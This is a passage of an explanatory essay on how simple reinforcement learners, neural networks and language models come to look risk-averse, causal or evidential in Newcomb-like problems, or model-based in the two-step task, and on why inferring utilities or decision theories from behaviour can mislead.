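They also raised the top of the risky arm's range to 1.2, so its mean reward was 0.1, compared with 0 for the safe arm. An expected-reward maximiser that knew this would always take the risky arm. The ε-greedy learner favoured the safe arm for a long time, although this kind of exploration guarantees that it eventually learns to prefer the risky one.

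An observer who assumed that the learner maximised expected utility could explain this early behaviour with the utility function u(x) = x − x²/4. The safe arm has a utility of 0. The risky arm's average payoff is 0.1 and its average squared payoff is about 0.413, so its expected utility is 0.1 − 0.413/4, or about −0.003. But an agent with this utility function would refuse the risky arm however well it knew the odds, whereas the learner switches to it once it has enough data. A concave function fitted to the later choices would have to be less curved, and no fixed concave function fits the whole record.

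We could tell the two apart by showing the learner what reward the risky arm would have given in the rounds when it chose the safe one. This would correct its underestimates and remove the bias, but an agent with a concave utility function would still prefer the safe arm.

The mistake could matter outside the laboratory. Haupt and Narayanan describe a lender whose algorithm rejects applicants with more variable credit histories, even though they are as likely to repay as others. In *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (2026), they argue that recommendation systems respond both to how well an item is expected to suit a user and to how noisy the signals of that match are. Someone studying either system from outside might conclude that its owner dislikes risk, even though nobody chose to penalise risk.

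The same bias appears in the other simple learner described earlier, which moves a stored value a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* reports that such a learner becomes risk-averse if the fraction is large or if it picks the highest-valued option too consistently. A large fraction gives a single bad payoff too much influence, and a learner that picks too consistently rarely goes back to check lower-valued options.

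### Corrections, and the case for optimism

Haupt and Narayanan tested two ways to make ε-greedy neutral about risk. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the probability of choosing that arm at the time, so payoffs from unlikely choices count more. With ε at 0.1, a payoff from the less favoured arm is multiplied by about 4.5 and one from the favoured arm by about 1.03. The running total then moves rarely but far when it is negative, and often but less far when it is positive. These two effects cancel, so the total is equally likely to be positive or negative.

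This correction needs plenty of exploration, and in a simulation it failed when a third, worse arm was present. The more obvious correction is to divide by the probability itself, which makes the estimates unbiased. But it overcorrects and makes the learner risk-seeking, so unbiased estimates of reward don't guarantee risk-neutral choices.

The other correction, optimism, adds a bonus of ρ × √(log t / N) to each arm's average, where t is the round, N is the number of times the learner has tried the arm and ρ sets the strength. In round 1,000, with ρ at 2, an arm tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.66 and an arm tried 990 times gets 0.17. The learner therefore tries the risky arm again before long, even if its early average was terrible. With a large enough ρ, this corrects the bias for any number of arms, but in a simulation with ρ at 0.02 the bias remained.

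Optimism also helps in problems much harder than choosing between arms. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) considers an agent with a finite list of hypotheses about its environment, one of which is true. In the simplest case, a deterministic environment, the agent acts on whichever hypothesis predicts the highest return and drops it if an observation contradicts it. If the agent never drops a hypothesis, it must be getting the return that hypothesis predicted, which is at least as high as the best return possible under the true one. The agent therefore ends up acting optimally. An agent that weights the hypotheses by probability and maximises expected return has no such guarantee.

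*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) gives an example with six positions in a row. The agent starts at the first, where the reward is 0. The next four give −1 each. The last gives either +1 or −1 for as long as the agent stays, and the agent considers both equally likely. With a discount of 0.9, walking to the end is worth about 3.1 if the last position is good. If it is bad, walking there and back is worth about −6.1. The expected value of the trip is about −1.5, so an expected utility maximiser stays put and never learns whether the last position is good, whereas an optimistic agent makes the trip.

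Bowling and colleagues describe the 2015 paper as showing that expected utility maximisation alone can be strictly worse than optimism. Maximisation does have the weaker guarantee, but optimists don't necessarily earn more on average. If the last position really is good half the time, the optimist loses 1.5 per trip in expectation and the maximiser loses nothing. The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount of 0.95, the trip has a positive expected value of about 2.6, so the maximiser makes it too. Sunehag and Hutter warn that their guarantees concern only how well an agent eventually acts given what has already happened, so an agent that destroys itself early can satisfy them.

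An optimist's choices can also be impossible to explain with one set of probabilities. An optimist might bet that a coin will land heads and also take the opposite bet, because each looks profitable under some hypothesis. Sunehag and Hutter defend this on the grounds that an agent sometimes learns an outcome only by accepting the bet. So an agent's willingness to take risks may reflect a rule for gathering information rather than a taste for risk.

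### Larger learners

It is less clear whether large networks acquire the same bias. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) trained networks with memory on many two-armed problems, so that each network learned a general strategy for exploring a new pair of arms. One arm paid a fixed amount and the other a variable amount, and each problem lasted 20 rounds. They trained four networks with an update rule that favoured or penalised variance, and a fifth with the ordinary, nominally risk-neutral rule.

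In the last round, the fifth network was slightly risk-averse. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to the noisy exploration used in training, but did not test this. Another explanation is possible, because Denrell shows that even ideal Bayesian learners, whose beliefs are right on average, mostly underestimate an option if they sample it less after bad results. A perfect reward maximiser might therefore also favour the fixed arm by round 20, in which case the network's risk aversion would not be a flaw in its training.

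The networks trained to avoid variance were harder to describe. Over a large range of problems, they chose partly at random, with probabilities that seemed to depend on the variable arm's mean but not on the fixed arm's payoff. A utility function defined on payoffs can't account for that, because raising the fixed arm's payoff should make that arm more attractive.

*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) simulates 50 households that decide every quarter how much to spend and save, and that sometimes lose their jobs. The reward is the utility of what they spend, so there is no gap between reward and utility. Each household uses a small neural network to estimate the future value of its savings, then chooses how much to spend by maximising present utility plus this estimate. The networks all start out closely matching the solution a fully informed expected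 utility maximiser would use. The households do not explore deliberately, and they update their networks after every quarter.

Experience then moves them away from that solution. Losing a job makes the future worse than the network predicted, so the update lowers its estimates. The estimates fall most near the household's current level of savings and less at higher levels, which makes extra savings look more valuable. Households that have been unemployed more therefore spend less than others with the same income and assets, although this effect was only about a tenth of the size that economists have estimated for real households. The error comes from how the network applies what it learns in one situation to others, not from the hot stove effect, since no household stops sampling an option.

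The update also makes the value of extra savings fall faster as savings grow, so the household spends more of any windfall. Two years into the simulation, unemployed households that had started with few assets spent 50 cents of each extra dollar, while those that had started with more spent 34 cents. Kaplowitz compares these figures with 53 and 29 cents in data from the 2020 recession. The gap in the simulation was only weakly significant, and it disappeared when Kaplowitz sorted households by assets after 15 quarters or more. In longer simulations, the households appeared to drift back towards the rational solution.

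Kaplowitz tested whether pessimism about unemployment could explain the low spending, using an agent that maximised expected utility but believed the chances of losing a job and of staying unemployed were 1.5 times their true values. Like the learning households, this agent spent less, but it spent a smaller share of a windfall, whereas the households spent a larger share.

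## Learners facing Newcomb's problem

In some environments, unlike those in the previous section, a learner's own habits of choice change the reward from an option. For example, other drivers treat a self-driving car differently once they know how it usually drives. In such environments, "expected utility" can have two meanings, with different acts maximising each, and the same learning rule can lead to either act.

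### Two ways to calculate expected utility

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophy. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A very reliable predictor has already put 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor expected.

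People who one-box nearly always leave with a million, which seems a good reason to one-box. But the predictor has already acted, so taking both boxes yields 1,000 more whatever is in the opaque box.

Each argument corresponds to an expected utility calculation. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and utility equals dollars. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. One-boxing then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000, and two-boxing has 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. Since the choice cannot change the contents of the box, the probability q that it is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing has an expected utility of q × 1,000,000, and two-boxing has 1,000 more, whatever q is.

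According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, evidential and causal decision theory both require agents to maximise expected utility, and both appear to define it as an average over possible states of the world. They differ on whether those states must be probabilistically independent of the act or only causally independent of it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't settle this, because it starts from lotteries whose probabilities are already fixed.

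Causal decision theorists predictably leave Newcomb's problem with less money than evidential decision theorists. The latter have trouble with a different case, the smoking lesion, an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless but a genetic lesion causes both smoking and cancer. On a simple evidential calculation, someone who enjoys smoking should abstain, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining can't remove it. Some defenders reply that a more careful evidential reasoner would smoke.

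### Rewards that depend on the policy

A trial-and-error learner uses neither theory, but its behaviour may come to resemble one of them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens to learners that store a value for each action. In a Newcomblike environment, the reward and the next state can depend directly on the agent's policy, as well as on the current state and action.

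Bell and colleagues expect such environments to be common wherever AI systems deal with people. Suppose a manufacturer tests a self-driving car by having it pick a careful or an aggressive style at random each morning, and other drivers can't tell which. If careful days bring far fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, careful driving will look better. But once drivers learn that a whole fleet is always careful, they may cut in front of it, which lengthens its journeys and removes some of the safety benefit. The trial correctly compared two actions under the random policy, but the manufacturer needed to compare two policies.

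In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. With the usual sums of money, the average payoffs are:

| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Payoff from one-boxing | Payoff from two-boxing | Average payoff of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |
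| 0.9 | 900,000 | 901,000 | 900,100 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 101,000 | 100,900 |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In every row, two-boxing pays 1,000 more than one-boxing. A learner whose stored values are kept up to date with its policy will therefore two-box more often, which lowers p and the payoff from both actions. Two-boxing still pays 1,000 more, so p keeps falling until it reaches 0 and the learner earns 1,000 a round, whereas always one-boxing would have earned 1,000,000. Methods that adjust the policy directly have the same problem, because their average update favours whichever action pays more under the current policy and does not account for the effect of p on the box.

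Bell and colleagues explain this with a concept from decision theory, ratifiability. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward available to an agent that follows that policy. Always two-boxing is ratifiable, because the opaque box is then empty, so two-boxing gives 1,000 and one-boxing gives 0. If the agent always one-boxes, the opaque box is full and two-boxing would give 1,001,000 instead of 1,000,000, so that policy is not ratifiable. Any mixture of the two also fails, because it sometimes one-boxes, which gives 1,000 less than two-boxing.

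They prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that it eventually picks the action with the highest stored value almost every time and that its values become accurate for whatever policy it settles on. If the learner settled on a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, its stored value for another action would eventually be higher. It would then switch to that action, which contradicts the assumption that it had settled. Standard algorithms meet the accuracy condition if they keep exploring and use suitable learning rates, and if rewards change smoothly with the policy.

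A ratifiable policy need not be the best policy, even among ratifiable ones. In another of their examples, the learner plays against an opponent that draws its action from the learner's own policy. Both get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. Always choosing B is ratifiable, because the learner would get 0 if it switched to A while the opponent still chose B. A learner can therefore settle on B and get 1 each time, when always choosing A would get it 2.

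The exploration condition also matters. A learner that stops exploring early can settle on one-boxing because it never discovers that two-boxing would pay an extra 1,000. It then earns 999,000 more per round than a better-informed learner that has settled on two-boxing.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle. An ε-greedy learner that favours one-boxing and explores very rarely usually gets 1,001,000 when it does try two-boxing, so its average for two-boxing eventually overtakes its average for one-boxing. The learner switches, the predictor starts leaving the box empty, and two-boxing pays 1,000. Within a round or so, the average for two-boxing falls below the old average for one-boxing, which the learner has had little chance to update. The learner switches back, and it takes about a thousand more exploratory tries to make two-boxing look better again. Its policy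 never converges, but it one-boxes nearly all the time and earns close to a million a round. Bell and colleagues' separate results on how often learners take each action in the long run allow this. A learner therefore ends up two-boxing if its values track its policy closely, but a learner with out-of-date values can earn much more.

### Learners that cannot settle

Certain learners can't converge to any policy in some problems, such as Death in Damascus. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death goes to whichever city he predicts the traveller will be in. Bell and colleagues set the reward at 10 for survival and 0 for death. If the traveller stays in Damascus with probability 0.95, the average reward is 0.5 for staying and 9.5 for fleeing. Such a learner therefore comes to favour Aleppo, and once it chooses Aleppo with probability 0.95, the two averages are reversed.

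Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and also the best one, with an average reward of 5. An ε-greedy learner can't follow it. The learner picks the city with the higher estimated value, with a probability that approaches 1 as exploration fades, so it keeps switching from one city to the other. An observer might infer that it prefers Damascus, and later that it prefers Aleppo, although its reward function never changed.

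Another kind of learner, softmax, chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its stored value, so it can keep mixing actions. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners on a variant in which going to Aleppo gives a reward of 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, which makes the average reward about 6.67 in either city. The learners reliably found this policy if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

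Softmax doesn't always help, however. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, but learning pushes a softmax learner away from that mixture whenever it comes close. They prove that the learner's policy will almost surely never converge. They suspect, but haven't proved, that the same is true in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the opponent chooses moves with the learner's probabilities and a loss takes away ten times as much reward as a win gives. In simulations of this game, ε-greedy learners cycled through the three moves for longer and longer periods.

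### When the predictor tracks the act

In most philosophical versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary reinforcement learning environment if the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor fails to anticipate. With 99% accuracy, the learner's average reward approaches 990,000 after one-boxing and 11,000 after two-boxing, so it learns to one-box.

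*Doing what has worked well in the past* (Oesterheld, 2018) gives a general argument that agents following the law of effect come to act as evidential decision theory recommends. In each Newcomb-like problem, such an agent chooses the act that was followed by high rewards in similar problems. The average reward that has followed an act estimates the expected reward given that act, which is the quantity evidential decision theory maximises. Applying causal decision theory also requires knowing what the agent would have received if it had acted differently with the same boxes, which past rewards don't show. Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove but thinks it helps to explain how simple learning programs behave. In an early experiment, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) found that unmodified learning algorithms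 reached the "maximum expected utility solution" to Newcomb's problem, a label that usually means one-boxing.

Oesterheld's argument is compatible with Bell and colleagues' theorem. In both, the learner estimates the average reward that follows each action. The act is evidence about what is in the box if the predictor predicts the act itself. But if the predictor knows only the agent's probabilities of choosing each act, the act drawn from them provides no further evidence, so the evidential and causal calculations agree. Even an evidential reasoner would two-box in that case, if it knew its own probabilities exactly and was choosing only the present act.

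A learner can learn to one-box against a predictor that reads policies by assigning values to whole policies. It then compares a run of always one-boxing, worth 1,000,000 a round, with a run of always two-boxing, worth 1,000. Bell and colleagues report that most earlier work on learning in Newcomblike problems used this approach and usually found that the learner converged to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those it considered.

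In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that scores whole policies. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box held 1 dollar and the opaque box held 10 dollars or nothing. Switching from always two-boxing to always one-boxing gives up 1 dollar but raises the chance of a full box by 2α − 1, where α is the predictor's accuracy. One-boxing earns more on average if 10 × (2α − 1) > 1, or α > 55%, and the agent one-boxed in exactly those cases. But its designers had told it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

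These results make it risky to infer an agent's decision theory or utility function from its behaviour in one environment. The same program can act like a causal decision theorist against one predictor and an evidential one against another. An observer who assumed that it always maximised the expected reward of its policy might see it two-box and wrongly conclude that it assigned no utility to the million.

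### When a grader estimates the outcome

The reward may also come from an overseer who cannot see the outcome. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that wants the highest possible score from an overseer, who tries to score each act by the utility it achieved. If the overseer sees how much money the agent got, the score depends only on that amount, so the agent's own decision theory determines what it does.

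If someone invests the money out of sight, the overseer can judge the result only from the agent's act. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an overseer who reasons evidentially gives one-boxing a score of 900,000 and two-boxing 101,000. An overseer who reasons causally assumes the box is just as likely to be full whichever act the agent chooses, and so scores two-boxing 1,000 higher. The agent then acts as the overseer's theory recommends, whichever theory the agent itself uses.

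Once the agent has acted, causal and evidential decision theory agree that the evidential figure is the best estimate of what it earned. But if an overseer who accepts causal decision theory uses these accurate estimates as scores, the agent will one-box, which the overseer considers a mistake. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, and leaves open which theory, if any, describes current reinforcement learning algorithms.

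### What language models answer

Language models can say what they would choose in Newcomb's problem without ever having faced it. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal test from early 2026, asked seven models for their "personal" answers. (A "thirder" gives a particular answer to a separate probability puzzle.) All seven chose one box: the American models ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max. Professional philosophers are much more divided. In a 2020 survey, the largest group, about 39%, chose both boxes.

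The test then asked whether the models would change their answers if the opaque box could hold only 1,001 dollars instead of a million. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing now has an evidential expected value of about 991 and two-boxing about 1,010, so both theories recommend two-boxing. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched. Grok calculated roughly the same two figures as DeepSeek but still chose one box. Most of the models also said they would smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which a simple evidential reasoner would not do. (Qwen declined to give a personal answer.)

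The test's author suggests that the answers fit functional decision theory best. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere the procedure runs, including inside the predictor. The agent therefore takes one box, because the prediction depends on the procedure, and smokes, because the lesion does not. But the author used only a few prompts, and found that the models' stated confidence varied with small changes in wording.

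An earlier test, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, gives reason to doubt that the models apply any such theory consistently. In its pilot results, the models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves in a prisoner's dilemma than to one-box, although the two problems are structured similarly. Suppose two copies each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. If the other copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 3p + 1. Defecting earns 1 more whatever p is, just as two-boxing always earns 1,000 more, but two copies that both cooperate each get 3, and two that both defect each get only 1.

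These stated answers are weaker evidence of how an agent chooses than learned behaviour is. The models' training text includes long debates about Newcomb's problem, and people who rated their answers during training may have preferred one-boxing, so a model may be repeating a popular view. The money is also imaginary, so a model gains or loses nothing by its answer, and what it says it would do may differ from what it does. With a trained learner, experimenters know the rewards and can change the predictor to see whether the choices change too. To run a comparable test on a language model, they would train it over many rounds with real rewards, once against a predictor that tracks its acts and once against one that reads its probabilities.

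## The two-step task and the signs of planning

The learners that faced Newcomb's problem only kept track of average rewards, yet they ended up choosing as one decision theory or another recommends. An observer who saw only their choices could easily have thought they were reasoning about the predictor. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the two-step task to avoid this mistake. It is meant to reveal, from choices alone, whether a decision-maker predicts where its actions lead. AI researchers have since given the task to neural networks and language models, and some of them choose as a planner would, though it is less clear that they plan.

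### A reward after an unlikely transition

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the original task, in which each trial has two stages. A participant first picks one of two symbols, A or B. A leads to a green screen 70% of the time and a blue one 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. On either screen the participant picks again between two options, each with its own chance of paying money. Those chances drift slowly, so the participant always has something to learn, but the 70% and 30% stay fixed.

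Suppose someone picks A, makes the rare transition to blue, and wins money. A habit-like learner and a planner will change their preference for A in opposite directions. Suppose both start with every value at 0.5 and use a learning rate of 0.2. To keep the arithmetic short, each colour has a single value.

The habit-like learner stores one value for A and one for B. Choosing A has just led to a reward, so A's value rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, while B's stays at 0.5. The learner picks A again, whatever the colour of the screen between the choice and the reward.

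The planner credits the reward to blue, whose value rises to 0.6, and then works out what each symbol is worth:

- A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

The planner switches to B because B is more likely than A to lead to blue. If blue had given no reward, its value would have fallen to 0.4, making A worth 0.47 and B 0.43, and the planner would have stayed with A.

| Last trial | Habit-like learner | Planner |
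|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

Only the rare transitions distinguish the two learners. Real choices are noisy, so analysts compare how often someone repeats the first-step choice after each kind of trial. Each trial is in effect a small devaluation test. The payoff changes what a colour is worth, and the next trial shows whether that change has affected the choice that leads to the colour. Both learners favour more reward over less, so the task tests only how an agent decides, not what its utility function is.

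The 17 people in the experiment fitted neither column. Like a habit-like learner, they were more likely to repeat their first choice after a reward, but this effect was smaller after a rare transition. In a model that mixed the two strategies, the median participant gave 61% of the weight to stored values and 39% to planning. Participants also tended to repeat their last choice whatever had happened.

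Planning earns almost no extra reward on the original two-step task. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) simulated a habit-like learner and a planner on this task, each with the best settings they could find. The habit-like learner earned a reward on 55.8% of trials and the planner on 55.7%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off* also found that planning brings no advantage in this version. Training a network by reward on it would therefore not favour planning.

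### A planner's pattern from model-free training

*Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) therefore used a version of the task in which planning increases reward. Common transitions happened 75% of the time. One second-stage state gave a reward of 1 on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and the two could swap at random between ten-trial episodes. The better first choice has an expected reward of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 per trial, and the worse one 0.3.

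The agent was a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from one step to the next and so acts as a memory. At each step it received its current state, its last action and its last reward. The training algorithm was model-free. It changed the network's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds to its inputs) to favour actions that had led to more reward.

The experimenters then froze the weights and ran new episodes. The network still identified within each episode which state was giving rewards, and its choices matched the planner's column of the table. When it won a reward after a rare transition, it tended to switch. When they withheld the reward from its inputs, it did no better than chance.

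The training algorithm and the network it trains both learn, but at different speeds. The algorithm changes the network's weights over many episodes. The trained network learns within ten trials, and because its weights no longer change, it must hold what it learns in its activity. The training algorithm is model-free, but the trained network's own learning may not be.

In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, a network had five pulls on a set of eleven levers. One of the first ten levers gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, so choosing among them at random gave 1.4 per pull on average. The eleventh gave only 0.55 on average, but the exact amount revealed which lever gave 5. The network learned to pull the eleventh lever first and then the best one four times, for an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. It gave up immediate reward for information, which an ε-greedy learner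 does only by chance. Anyone who predicted habit-like behaviour because the training algorithm was model-free would have been wrong in both experiments.

### Habits that look like plans

Wang and colleagues caution that their two-step result can be interpreted in other ways. They cite Akam and colleagues, who had built learners that appear to plan without predicting anything.

These learners faced a simplified task much like Wang and colleagues'. The common transition happened 80% of the time, each second-stage state had just one option, and the two states paid off 80% and 20% of the time, swapping over every so often. The simplest of the impostors treats the end of the last trial as a signal, much as a rat might treat a light above a lever. There are four possible signals, and the learner stores separate values for A and B under each. With experience it settles on a fixed rule:

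- reward on green: pick A
- reward on blue: pick B
- no reward on green: pick B
- no reward on blue: pick A

In the diagnostic case, the learner picks A, lands on blue and gets a reward, so the rule has it pick B next. A planner would also switch, and the two make the same choice in the other three cases. But the learner has only learned that A tends to be rewarded after a reward on green, and it has no record that A usually leads to green.

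An observer can tell this learner from a planner by looking at the effect of earlier trials, because a planner's values reflect many past trials and the rule uses only the last one. A second learner that doesn't plan is much harder to distinguish. It estimates the probability that green is currently the better colour, updates it by Bayes' rule after every trial, and picks A when green is probably better and B otherwise. Its choices depended on past trials in much the same way as the planner's, even several trials back, and it earned about as much. Akam and colleagues could still separate the two by fitting a statistical model of each to the choices and seeing which fitted better, but that works only if the observer has thought of the right alternatives.

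Wang and colleagues' network received the last state, action and reward, and it had a memory, so it could have learned either to plan or to follow a fixed rule. Because the transition probabilities were the same in every episode, a rule linking "this state is currently rewarded" to "take this action" would have gained as much reward as working out the consequences afresh each time. Training therefore favoured exploiting the structure of the task, but not doing so by planning.

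Even a plain stored-value learner can show part of the planner's pattern in the simplified task, through a statistical artefact. When such a learner strongly favours one symbol, that symbol is usually the better one. Better choices lead more often to rewards after common transitions and to no reward after rare ones. Those two kinds of trial therefore include more cases where the learner already had a strong preference and would have repeated its choice anyway. Analysts can correct for this by controlling for whether each choice was the better one. Wang and colleagues used the conventional analysis, so the artefact may have contributed to their result.

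The task can also fail to detect a real planner. Akam and colleagues simulated one that revised its estimate of the transitions after every trial. If it gives nearly all the weight to the latest transition, then after picking A and landing on blue, it expects A to lead to blue again. A reward on blue therefore makes it pick A again, as a habitual agent would.

A stricter test would change the transitions and let the agent see, without any rewards, that A now usually leads to blue. A planner would change its first choice at once, while both impostors would keep to their rules. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used a version in which the transitions sometimes reversed and a cue announced each reversal. Its agent consisted of two recurrent networks, a simple one that proposed an action and a more flexible one that could override it, and with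 some settings its choices showed the planner's pattern. But if training includes the reversals, a rule with eight entries instead of four can handle them, so the test needs a kind of change that training never included. If that isn't possible, researchers can look inside the network, as they have with one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Language models on the task

The first language-model results on the two-step task are now mainly of historical interest. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) turned the task into a story about spaceships that usually reach the planet they set out for, where aliens trade treasure or junk. Binz and Schulz ran 200 simulations of 20 rounds each with OpenAI's GPT-3. After a rare transition, in which the spaceship reached a different planet, GPT-3 became less likely to pick the same spaceship again if it had found treasure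 and more likely to if it had found junk. Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 took a model-based approach.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on the task. Larger models behaved more like planners, and GPT-4 did so to a greater degree than people. In a smaller test with five models, the score for model-based choice rose by about 119% on average when the prompt asked them to step back and identify the relevant principles before answering, and by about 65% when it asked them to reason step by step. The same trained network can therefore look more or less like a planner depending on the prompt.

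These results give little evidence about what training by reward produces, because GPT-3 had learned mainly by predicting text. GPT-3 may also have only appeared to plan, since a model that reads the whole record of past rounds can easily follow a rule about where the last treasure turned up.

### Habits without values

The habit-like learner in the two-step task stores how much reward each action has brought. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig argue in *Habits without Values* that habits may not store this information. In their model, an action becomes more habitual each time the agent takes it, whether or not it brings reward.

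In the two-lever program described at the start, three rewarded presses with a learning rate of 0.1 raised the stored value of the left lever to 0.271. A simple value-free habit could use the same arithmetic, moving the strength of the latest action a tenth of the way towards 1 after each press. That strength would also reach 0.271 after three presses, whether or not any of them earned a reward.

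*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, describes a simulated agent that combines a habit of this sort with a second system that tracks value. For 1,000 trials, action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did, and then the two swapped. The value system soon came to favour B, but the habit went on favouring A until the agent had been choosing B consistently for some time. The habit copies whatever the agent does, including actions driven by the value system, so a long run of sensible choices turns into a habit. This is how the theory explains the effect of overtraining in rats.

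A model-free learner eventually adjusts when an outcome becomes worthless, whereas habits are supposed to be independent of outcomes, so *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* objects to treating the two as the same. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues would class both model-free and model-based learning as goal-directed, since both rely on expected reward, and treat habit separately. They point out that damage to particular brain regions separates habits from goal-directed actions fairly cleanly, whereas model-free and model-based calculations seem to involve much the same regions. A value-free habit would also produce the tendency of Daw and colleagues' participants to repeat a choice regardless of reward.

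Value-free habits are a problem for anyone inferring preferences from behaviour. Such a habit contains no numbers that could serve as utilities, but an observer can still fit utilities to the behaviour, and they will be highest for whatever the agent has done most. If a supervisor made an agent pick A a thousand times and then let it choose, the agent would keep picking A out of habit, and the observer would report a strong preference for A.

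Something similar happens in artificial systems. In a separate task, Binz and Schulz found that GPT-3 favoured whichever option it had already seen more often, for no good reason. They suspect this came partly from its training, since a phrase that has just appeared in a text is likely to appear again.

### Devaluing an outcome for a machine

A devaluation test avoids some of the two-step task's problems, because the outcome loses its value without the agent taking the action that earns it. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, describe how to run one on an AI agent. They want to know whether a machine could help psychiatrists decide between two explanations of compulsive behaviour, weak goal-directed control and excessive habit.

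Unlike in experiments with rats, the experimenter can start with two identical copies of an agent. The experimenter trains both to respond to cues for reward, one briefly and one at length. The experimenter then makes an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agents about the change. The agents get no feedback in the final test, as in the rats' unrewarded session.

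If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations make different predictions:

| | Excessive habit | Weak goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|
| Which copies keep responding | Only the one trained at length | Both, to a similar degree |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Intact | Impaired |
| Effect of silencing the pathway from cue to response | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome | The agent carries on |

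Schulz and Scheuber rely most on the last row because a simple task has many possible solutions, and behaviour is weak evidence of which one an agent uses. A language model's training text also includes descriptions of habits, so the model might reproduce the pattern from textbooks. To check, they would take a copy that has not had the training being tested, describe that training to it in words and see whether it behaves the same way. Silencing part of a network changes the mechanism without changing the text, but experimenters can do this only if they can separate the part that holds the habit from the rest of the network.

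For an agent trained purely by reward, the outcome has to be something it can observe. Setting a reward to zero in the code does not change an agent that never encounters the new reward. One could adapt a standard two-lever design that Akam and colleagues describe. The left lever earns red tokens and the right lever blue ones, each bringing a reward of 1. The experimenter then gives the agent free red tokens that bring no reward, while it can still learn, and returns it to the levers, which now give no tokens. A planner would stop pressing the left lever, but a stored-value learner would press both as before, since no press has yet led to a worthless token. The second lever guards against a false positive, because an agent that had merely become less active would press both less.

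Schulz and Scheuber propose their design but do not report running it. Moskovitz and colleagues ran a related test, called contingency degradation, on their reward-trained pair of networks. The agent first earned rewards for a particular action and later received them whether it acted or not. The longer the first phase had lasted, the longer the agent went on acting, as animals do. Training had penalised disagreement between the two networks, so when a long first phase taught the simple network the rewarded action, the flexible network became less likely to depart from that action. Disabling the simple network weakened the effect. But the agent continued to receive rewards during the test, so the result measures how fast it relearns. Experiments that change what OpenAI's model o3 believes about its grader come closer to a devaluation test.

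### Whether "goal-directed" means "model-based"

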